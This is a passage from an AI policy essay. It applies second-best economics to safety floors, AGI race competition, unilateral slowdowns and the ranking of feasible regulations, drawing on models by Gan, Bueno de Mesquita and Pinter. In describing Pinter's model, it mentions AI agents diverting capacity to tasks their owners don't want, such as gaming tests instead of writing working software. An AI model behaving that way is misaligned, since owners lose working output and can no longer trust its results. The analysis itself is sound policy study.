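
The loss of safety is more robust. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, for every split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor on the adapter lowers safety. When the adapter's safety work is ten times as expensive, unregulated safety is 0.275, and any floor between about 0.16 and 0.275 still lowers it. They also solve 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. A floor again lowers safety when it is just below the unregulated level and applies mainly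 to the adapter. In an example with three adapters, a floor of 1.2 lowers safety for two of them, and adding a floor of 0.8 for the maker prevents this.

All these results assume that customers pay for safety. If they didn't, unregulated companies would provide none, and no floor could reduce it. A floor is therefore more likely to backfire for reliability, which customers notice, than for a small risk of catastrophe, which falls mostly on other people. For a floor to backfire, the maker also has to be confident that the adapter will obey the rule and can do the work. An adapter may be unable to remove a dangerous ability that the maker left in a model. The adapter then couldn't legally sell the product, so the maker would have to fix the problem to earn anything.

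### More competition and more resources

In the earlier example, replacing the polluting monopolist with many competing companies lowers welfare from 90 to 80 if nobody taxes the pollution, even though economists usually count competition among the conditions for efficiency. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that competition can also be harmful in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people.

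Each firm in the model divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk that its AGI brings doom. Dividing the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

A simpler contest shows one reason why firms favour speed more when they have more rivals. Suppose each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total speed. A firm that goes 1 percent faster raises its chance of winning by about 0.5 percent if it has one equal rival, but by about 0.9 percent if it has nine. The benefit of making its own AGI safer, if it wins, is the same in both cases.

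Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms keep racing. In an article from the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well try to win. The rivals Tan describes deploy for a similar reason.

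Giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than this critical number, because they spend part of the extra on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are more firms than that. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a market with many firms and increase it in a market with few. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, so even a cap that makes AGI more dangerous delays it. Whether the delay is worth the added danger depends on what people outside the firms could do with the time.

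Much of this result concerns how firms divide their resources. In Gan's three-lab model, where a new lab brings its own computing power, adding labs also increases risk, but each lab may do less capability research.

This doesn't make every merger desirable or every new entrant harmful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare only in some environments, and a dominant AI company could overcharge customers or gain too much political power. A government project that put safety before speed would add a competitor, but it could still lower the risk by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to slow down. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. A government that offered the support without the limits could end up with more competitors than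 the critical number.

### A domestic limit when a foreign rival keeps racing

In Gan's race between three labs, a lab that slows down alone helps less than it might hope, but it doesn't make things worse. Gan's model of two countries is less reassuring. The follower is six months behind and accumulates safety knowledge half as fast as the leader, and the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both race.

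Two plausible domestic rules raise the probability of catastrophe when the follower is racing, although both lower it for the leading country considered alone. One is a monthly ceiling on risk, under which developers slow down just enough to keep the hazard at the permitted level and use the freed computing power for safety research. The other makes researchers work with models that are some months old instead of the newest ones. For the leading country alone, the ceiling lowers the probability from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule on older models lowers it to 68 percent.

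| Rule in the leading country | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI | Global probability of catastrophe | If the danger lasts until both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |
| Research with older models | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| 25% of computing power for safety, no slowdown | 41% | 16% | 57% | 99% |
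| 25% for safety, 5% for capability research | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |

The middle columns give the probability that the first catastrophe comes from each country's AI, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. Both rules that backfire make the leader's own AI less likely to cause the first catastrophe. They backfire because they slow the leader late in development, when models are very capable and every month is dangerous. This gives the follower time to nearly catch up, and the world then faces two highly capable systems for longer.

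Fixed shares of computing power avoid this. If the leading country's developers devote 5 percent to capability research and 25 percent to safety throughout, they spread out the delay and keep their lead. The global probability falls to 41 percent. Much of the benefit comes from safety research, since the safety share alone, with no slowdown, lowers the probability to 57 percent.

The leader also has to abandon the policy that would be optimal without a rival. If its labs followed the common rule and used 0.06 percent of their computing power for capability research while the follower raced, the country would lose its lead in less than 14 months. If safety research keeps its usual 5 percent, the best constant share for capability research that preserves the lead is 2.5 percent, about 40 times the share under the common rule, and the global probability of catastrophe is 57 percent. Beyond a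 certain point, more caution by the leader increases the global risk. At a share of 0.85 percent, close to the smallest that keeps the lead, the probability of catastrophe is 72 percent.

These figures, like the low ones for a mutual pause, depend on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes, perhaps because it can then defend everyone against the other's AI. A slower leader postpones that protection, which is why its caution can raise the global risk. Without this assumption, as the last column of the table shows, the race is so dangerous that neither of the late-acting rules makes it worse, but they hardly help either. Someone who doubts that the first country to finish could or would protect the rest has less reason to worry about slowing it down.

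In that case the follower's safety matters more than the leader's speed. If the leader spends 7.7 percent on capability research and 25 percent on safety, the global probability is 90 percent. It falls to 51 percent if the follower learns about safety at the leader's usual rate, and to 35 percent if the follower keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety findings. A country that slows down can therefore do more good by publishing what it learns about safety, provided those findings don't also help its rival build stronger models.

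Gan sets the follower's research programme in advance, so the follower never slows down in response to the leader's restraint or speeds up to exploit it. The calculations therefore show what could go wrong if a rival races regardless, but they can't establish that China or any other country would do so.

### A checklist for a partial step

Amodei's proposed waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days is a good test case because it would bind only American developers. Gan's rule on older research models is similar, though he doesn't model this proposal and the length of the delay could differ.

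- **Who and what stays unbound?** The list should include foreign rivals, companies elsewhere in the supply chain and firms that might enter the market. It should also include choices that the rule leaves to the companies it covers. Under the waiting period, American developers could still decide how much of the computing power freed by the delay to spend on safety.

- **How will they respond?** A regulator can compare what each unbound actor would gain by speeding up, slowing down or carrying on, before and after the rule. If nobody knows how a foreign rival will respond, the regulator should calculate the result for a rival that races regardless and for one that matches the restraint. A follower that relies on copying would also have less to copy while American research was slower. Inspections may be necessary to find out which response is happening.

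- **Does the lead or the effort move to someone less careful?** A waiting period early in development may leave the leader safely ahead, while the same wait near the end may let a rival draw level. Safety work can move too, as it does when a maker leaves it to an adapter. If either shift is likely, the government can require safety research during the wait, share the findings with the rival, or start the delays earlier. If the follower would still draw level near the most dangerous stage, the government should shorten the wait or make it conditional on a similar wait abroad.

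## Ranking the policies that can be carried out

A government that has checked one policy for backfire may still have several others to choose from. The one closest to the planner's optimum may not be the best, according to the theorem of the second best. The government should instead look for the constrained optimum, which is the best outcome it can achieve with the policies it can carry out.

To find the best policy it can carry out, a government lists the policies it could enact and enforce, then works out how every developer, including those abroad, would respond to each. It ranks the resulting outcomes by a stated measure, such as the probability of catastrophe or total welfare, which it can do without knowing the planner's optimum. It then repeats the calculation under other assumptions to see whether the order changes.

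### A common rule with at most 12 months of delay

In Gan's model of a race between three labs, the best common rule lengthens the most dangerous period of AI development from 18 to 69 months, which delays AI by more than four years. Politicians may refuse to wait that long. If they accept a delay of at most 12 months, the best rule has every lab put 7.7 percent of its computing power into capability research. The dangerous period then lasts 30 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent.

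The table ranks this rule among other policies. Gan gives all the figures in the middle column, and the 25 and 4 in the last column. The other three figures in the last column come from applying his formulas to the less dangerous scenario, where every policy's total hazard shrinks in the same proportion. The 19 percent also assumes that the other two labs don't respond.

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe if the race brings 75% | Probability if the race brings 25% |
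|---|---|---|
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 6% | 4% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 47% | 12% |
| Every lab spends 25% of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed | 54% | 15% |
| One lab slows down alone | 57% | 19% |
| No policy | 75% | 25% |

The order is the same in both columns, so a government can choose between these policies without settling how dangerous the race is. Part of this order also stays the same when Gan assumes a race of 36 months instead of 18. The best rule with a 12-month limit then lowers the probability from 75 to 43 percent, and the best rule without a limit lowers it to 4 percent.

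Other assumptions do change the order. If the labs learned nothing about safety during a delay, slower rules would only add danger and the race would rank first. A foreign rival could also make the 12-month limit a better choice than the unlimited rule. In Gan's model of two countries, a leading country that followed the unlimited rule on its own would soon lose its lead, while a research share of 7.7 percent would preserve it.

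The twelve-month limit allows about a quarter of the delay under the unlimited rule and achieves about 40 percent of its risk reduction. Politicians who refuse a thirteenth month would give up a further reduction of about two percentage points in the probability of catastrophe.

Developers may also respond by cheating. By Gan's payoff formula, a lab that breaks the unlimited rule while the others follow it raises its expected payoff by about 40 percent. Breaking the 12-month rule raises it by only about 7 percent, mainly because the lab can't get as far ahead. If the largest penalty the government can impose is worth 10 percent of a lab's expected payoff, labs will follow the 12-month rule and break the stricter, unlimited one. The 12-month rule is then the better policy, even though a planner who could count on obedience would rank it far below the unlimited rule.

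### Knowing the direction without the optimum

A government can sometimes know which way to change a policy without knowing where the optimum is. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, by Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements, gives an example. Firms in his model install AI capacity, and each firm's AI agent divides it between useful work and a task that the owner doesn't want. A software agent might work on passing its tests instead of writing software that does its job. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes.

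Each owner installs capacity until another unit costs as much as it earns. No firm is large enough to affect wages or the probability of the common loss, so owners take both as given. When all firms expand together, though, they cause three kinds of harm that no owner has counted:

- Firms compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful AI work needs those workers, so it becomes less profitable and agents divert more capacity.
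- The extra diversion makes a common loss more likely. Firms can then expect to keep less of their profits, which makes useful work less attractive to the agents and leads to still more diversion.
- People face a greater risk of losing part of their income.

Let W(A) be human welfare when every firm installs capacity A. At the market outcome, the effect of slightly more capacity is

W′(A) = P + F + R,

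where P is the effect through wages, F the effect of risk on the agents' incentives and R the direct effect of a more likely loss. The owners' own costs and earnings don't appear because they cancel at the market outcome. Pinter proves that P, F and R are all negative under his conditions, so welfare rises if every firm cuts its capacity slightly.

In Pinter's numerical illustration, firms install 1 unit of capacity. At that level, expansion has a welfare cost to society of 0.200 per unit of capacity and a benefit of 0.141. These figures are enough to show that firms should cut back, but not how far. To find that welfare is highest at 0.86 units, Pinter also needs the costs and benefits at other levels of capacity. If these change at a roughly steady rate, a government that cut capacity to about 0.72 units would leave welfare no higher than it was at 1 unit.

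The cut has to be coordinated because a firm that made it alone would lose some profit without changing wages or the common risk. One of the three labs in Gan's race can at least remove its own share of the hazard, but Pinter's economy has so many owners that one acting alone achieves practically nothing. A government could coordinate the cut by charging every firm for the capacity it installs.

The result requires that agents divert some capacity and that the feedback from risk to diversion is weak enough. If agents divert nothing, the owners' choice is already the best one. To measure the feedback, suppose that agents expect one more unit of diversion in the economy, and the added risk leads them to divert Γ more units. The result holds if Γ is below 1 but reverses above 1, where a small expansion raises welfare. Pinter asked four language models for plausible inputs, and their twelve central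 assessments all imply a Γ below 0.02. This is weak evidence, since the models had no data on how much capacity agents divert. The order in which firms make decisions matters less. If owners hire workers before the agents divide the capacity, P becomes zero, but F and R stay negative.

A cut can also affect the wrong firms. When Pinter divides the economy into two industries, expansion in one can make the other's product relatively scarce. This raises that product's price and draws AI capacity in its industry back to useful work. In his example, agents divert 61 percent of capacity in one industry and 0.25 percent in the other. The table shows the effect of a small charge on capacity, per unit of the charge.

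| Who pays the charge | Capacity where diversion is high | Capacity where diversion is low | Total diversion | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-diversion industry | −0.440 | +0.019 | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Both industries | −0.419 | −0.465 | −0.256 | +0.022 |
| Low-diversion industry | +0.021 | −0.484 | +0.024 | −0.007 |

Charging the high-diversion industry is best, but the government has to know which industry that is. Charging both achieves about three-quarters as much. It also raises welfare in all 27 versions of the example that Pinter tries, which differ in how much agents value the unwanted task. A government that can't tell the industries apart should therefore prefer charging both.

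All of this concerns losses that leave people with part of their income. Pinter's model doesn't include extinction or a race for a prize, so its case for a small cut doesn't establish how fast AI developers should go.

### Whether a ranking needs an ideal

Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether people choosing between imperfect options need to know the ideal one. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) criticised economists who notice that the world falls short of an ideal and conclude that it is inefficient. He called this the "nirvana approach" and wanted economists to compare real institutions instead. His main target was Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private firms invest too little in invention and that the government or another non-profit body should therefore finance it. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account,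 likens Arrow to a skating judge who watches only the first of two contestants and gives the prize to the second.

Demsetz thought that the nirvana approach encourages three fallacies, all of which people can commit in AI policy. The first is assuming that the grass is always greener on the other side. Someone who compares the 75 percent risk of Gan's race with the 6 percent of the common rule and concludes that regulation would work has assumed a regulator that catches every violation. The second is expecting a free lunch, as people do when they plan a pause between two countries without counting the cost of monitoring, which in Gan's example eventually exceeds the whole gain from the pause. The third is supposing that people could be different, as in a plan that works only if the heads of AI companies stop caring who wins.

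These are good reasons to distrust the 6 percent, but they aren't reasons to leave the companies alone, because an unregulated race is also a feasible option and has its own risk. The Fraser Institute goes further and treats a missing market as a success, because markets eliminate whatever costs more than it is worth. That reasoning fails for extinction, because nobody can insure against it, however much people would pay to avoid it.

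In a passage reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist (2021), Demsetz accepts one use for an ideal, which is as a standard against which economists can measure every practical alternative. This is harmless, but it doesn't affect the ranking. The 12-month rule is 41 percentage points worse than the common rule without a limit, and the safety requirement is 48 points worse. The safety requirement is therefore 7 points worse than the 12-month rule, and we can calculate that difference without knowing the 6 percent figure for the common rule without a limit.

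Amartya Sen made a similar argument in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Knowing that Everest is the highest mountain doesn't help anyone decide whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley. Closeness to the best option doesn't show which of two others is better, either. Someone who likes red wine best may still prefer white to a mixture, although the mixture is closer to red. In Gan's model, for example, the safety requirement leads the labs to do even more capability research, further from the 0.06 percent share under the best common rule, yet it makes a catastrophe less likely.

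The philosopher Gerald Gaus argues in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that pursuing an ideal can require people to give up improvements close at hand. Gaus (2018) gives the example of a society that scores 50 for justice and whose ideal would score 100. Letting voters instead of officials decide on public goods would bring its institutions closer to the ideal, but the rich might then control the decisions, which would lower the score to 40. Putting officials in charge of incomes would move its institutions further from the ideal but raise the score to 60.

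Such dilemmas arise because institutions affect one another. If a society can use markets, officials or votes in each of ten areas, it has 59,049 possible combinations, and nobody can judge a combination far from the current one by adding up its parts. Gaus therefore doubts that people can know much about an ideal so different from the society they live in. He expects them to revise that ideal as they get closer to it.

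A government could face this choice over a merger of AI labs. In Gan's model, a race between two labs is less dangerous than one between three. But if the ideal is a world where many companies and countries share control of AI under one safety rule, a merger would be a step away from it. By Gaus's reasoning, the government should give considerable weight to the merger's benefits, because it can predict them better than it can predict life under the ideal.

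The best-known defence of ideals comes from John Rawls, who began *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with the principles of a perfectly just society. A. John Simmons defended this approach against Sen in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), arguing that it matters which of two lower peaks is higher only if both are on equally feasible paths to the highest one. A reform that helps now may block a better one later, and people can't notice this without a long-run target. Wiens (2014) describes the resulting view, in which ideals are targets people should try to reach, "if only by incremental steps".

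Simmons's point can reverse a ranking. Suppose that the 12-month rule would use up all the political support for regulation, so that nothing stricter could follow. The safety requirement looks worse, with a risk of 54 percent compared with 47 percent under the 12-month rule. But it would bring inspectors into the labs, which might make the unlimited common rule possible soon enough to lower the risk to 6 percent. If the chance of that is more than about one in seven, the safety requirement is the better first step.

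A government can allow for this by ranking whole sequences of policies, weighted by how likely each is to happen, instead of single steps. If the later rule would lower the risk to 20 percent instead of 6, the safety requirement would still be the better first step as long as the later rule had more than about a one in five chance of being adopted. Simmons is right that a government should think about where a policy leads, but in this example it doesn't need to know the best possible outcome, only one that is better than the alternatives.

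The planner's optimum is more useful before the ranking starts, because it shows whether the possible reduction in risk is large enough to justify searching for better rules. If even a planner could lower the risk only from 75 to 74 percent, there would be little reason to search or to pay for inspectors.

### When one developer treats the optimum as permission

Someone who skips the ranking may base a decision directly on the risk a planner would accept, even though they lack the planner's powers to stop every developer, halt later and share the gains equally. In Jones's best-known example, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. A company that put the total risk from its own AI at 10 percent might therefore conclude that it was well within an acceptable range.

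A company can't keep the total risk down if it doesn't control its rivals. If three companies each took an independent one-in-three risk of causing extinction, the total risk would be about 70 percent, but people would not get three times the growth.

A state is closer to being a planner because it can impose binding rules on developers in its territory and tax their profits. It still can't halt a foreign programme, and it has no authority to accept a risk of extinction on behalf of people in other countries.

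A better defence for a company, which doesn't depend on the planner, is that other developers will build AI whether or not it takes part, so a careful company may lower the total risk by joining them. This argument is serious because Jones's planner compares AI with a world without AI, which no single company can choose. A critic who tells a company to stop because a planner would shut down all AI makes the same mistake as a company that treats the planner's figure as permission to build it.

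Whether taking part helps depends on what would happen otherwise. Gan's formulas allow a rough test if we use his alternative assumption that each lab adds its own hazard. With two labs racing, the probability of catastrophe is about 56 percent. A third lab that races as they do raises it to 75 percent. If the third lab instead follows the 0.06 percent rule, the probability is about 57 percent. The careful lab adds almost no risk, but its presence and caution alone don't make its rivals safer.

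Joining the race can reduce risk if the company keeps out a more dangerous lab. Suppose the company would be the third lab, and would go as fast as the other two but create half as much hazard. The total risk is then about 69 percent if it joins. If it stays out, the risk is 75 percent if an ordinary lab takes its place and 56 percent if nobody does. Joining therefore lowers the expected risk only if the chance of being replaced is more than about two-thirds. If the company is wrong about being safer, joining never lowers the risk in this example.

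The company could also influence its rivals by using its position to argue for a common rule, or by publishing safety research that they adopt, which makes a large difference in Gan's model of two countries. A research institute could do some of this without adding another competitor, although it might lack access to the most advanced models. A company that relies on this defence should therefore explain which of its contributions require it to build frontier AI.

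The planner's acceptable risk is irrelevant to this comparison. A company can defend taking part if doing so would lower the total risk from 75 to 69 percent, even though Jones's planner accepts only 33 percent. If taking part would raise the total risk from 1 to 2 percent, the company has to show that the benefits to everyone are worth the extra percentage point, because staying below 33 percent doesn't justify the increase.
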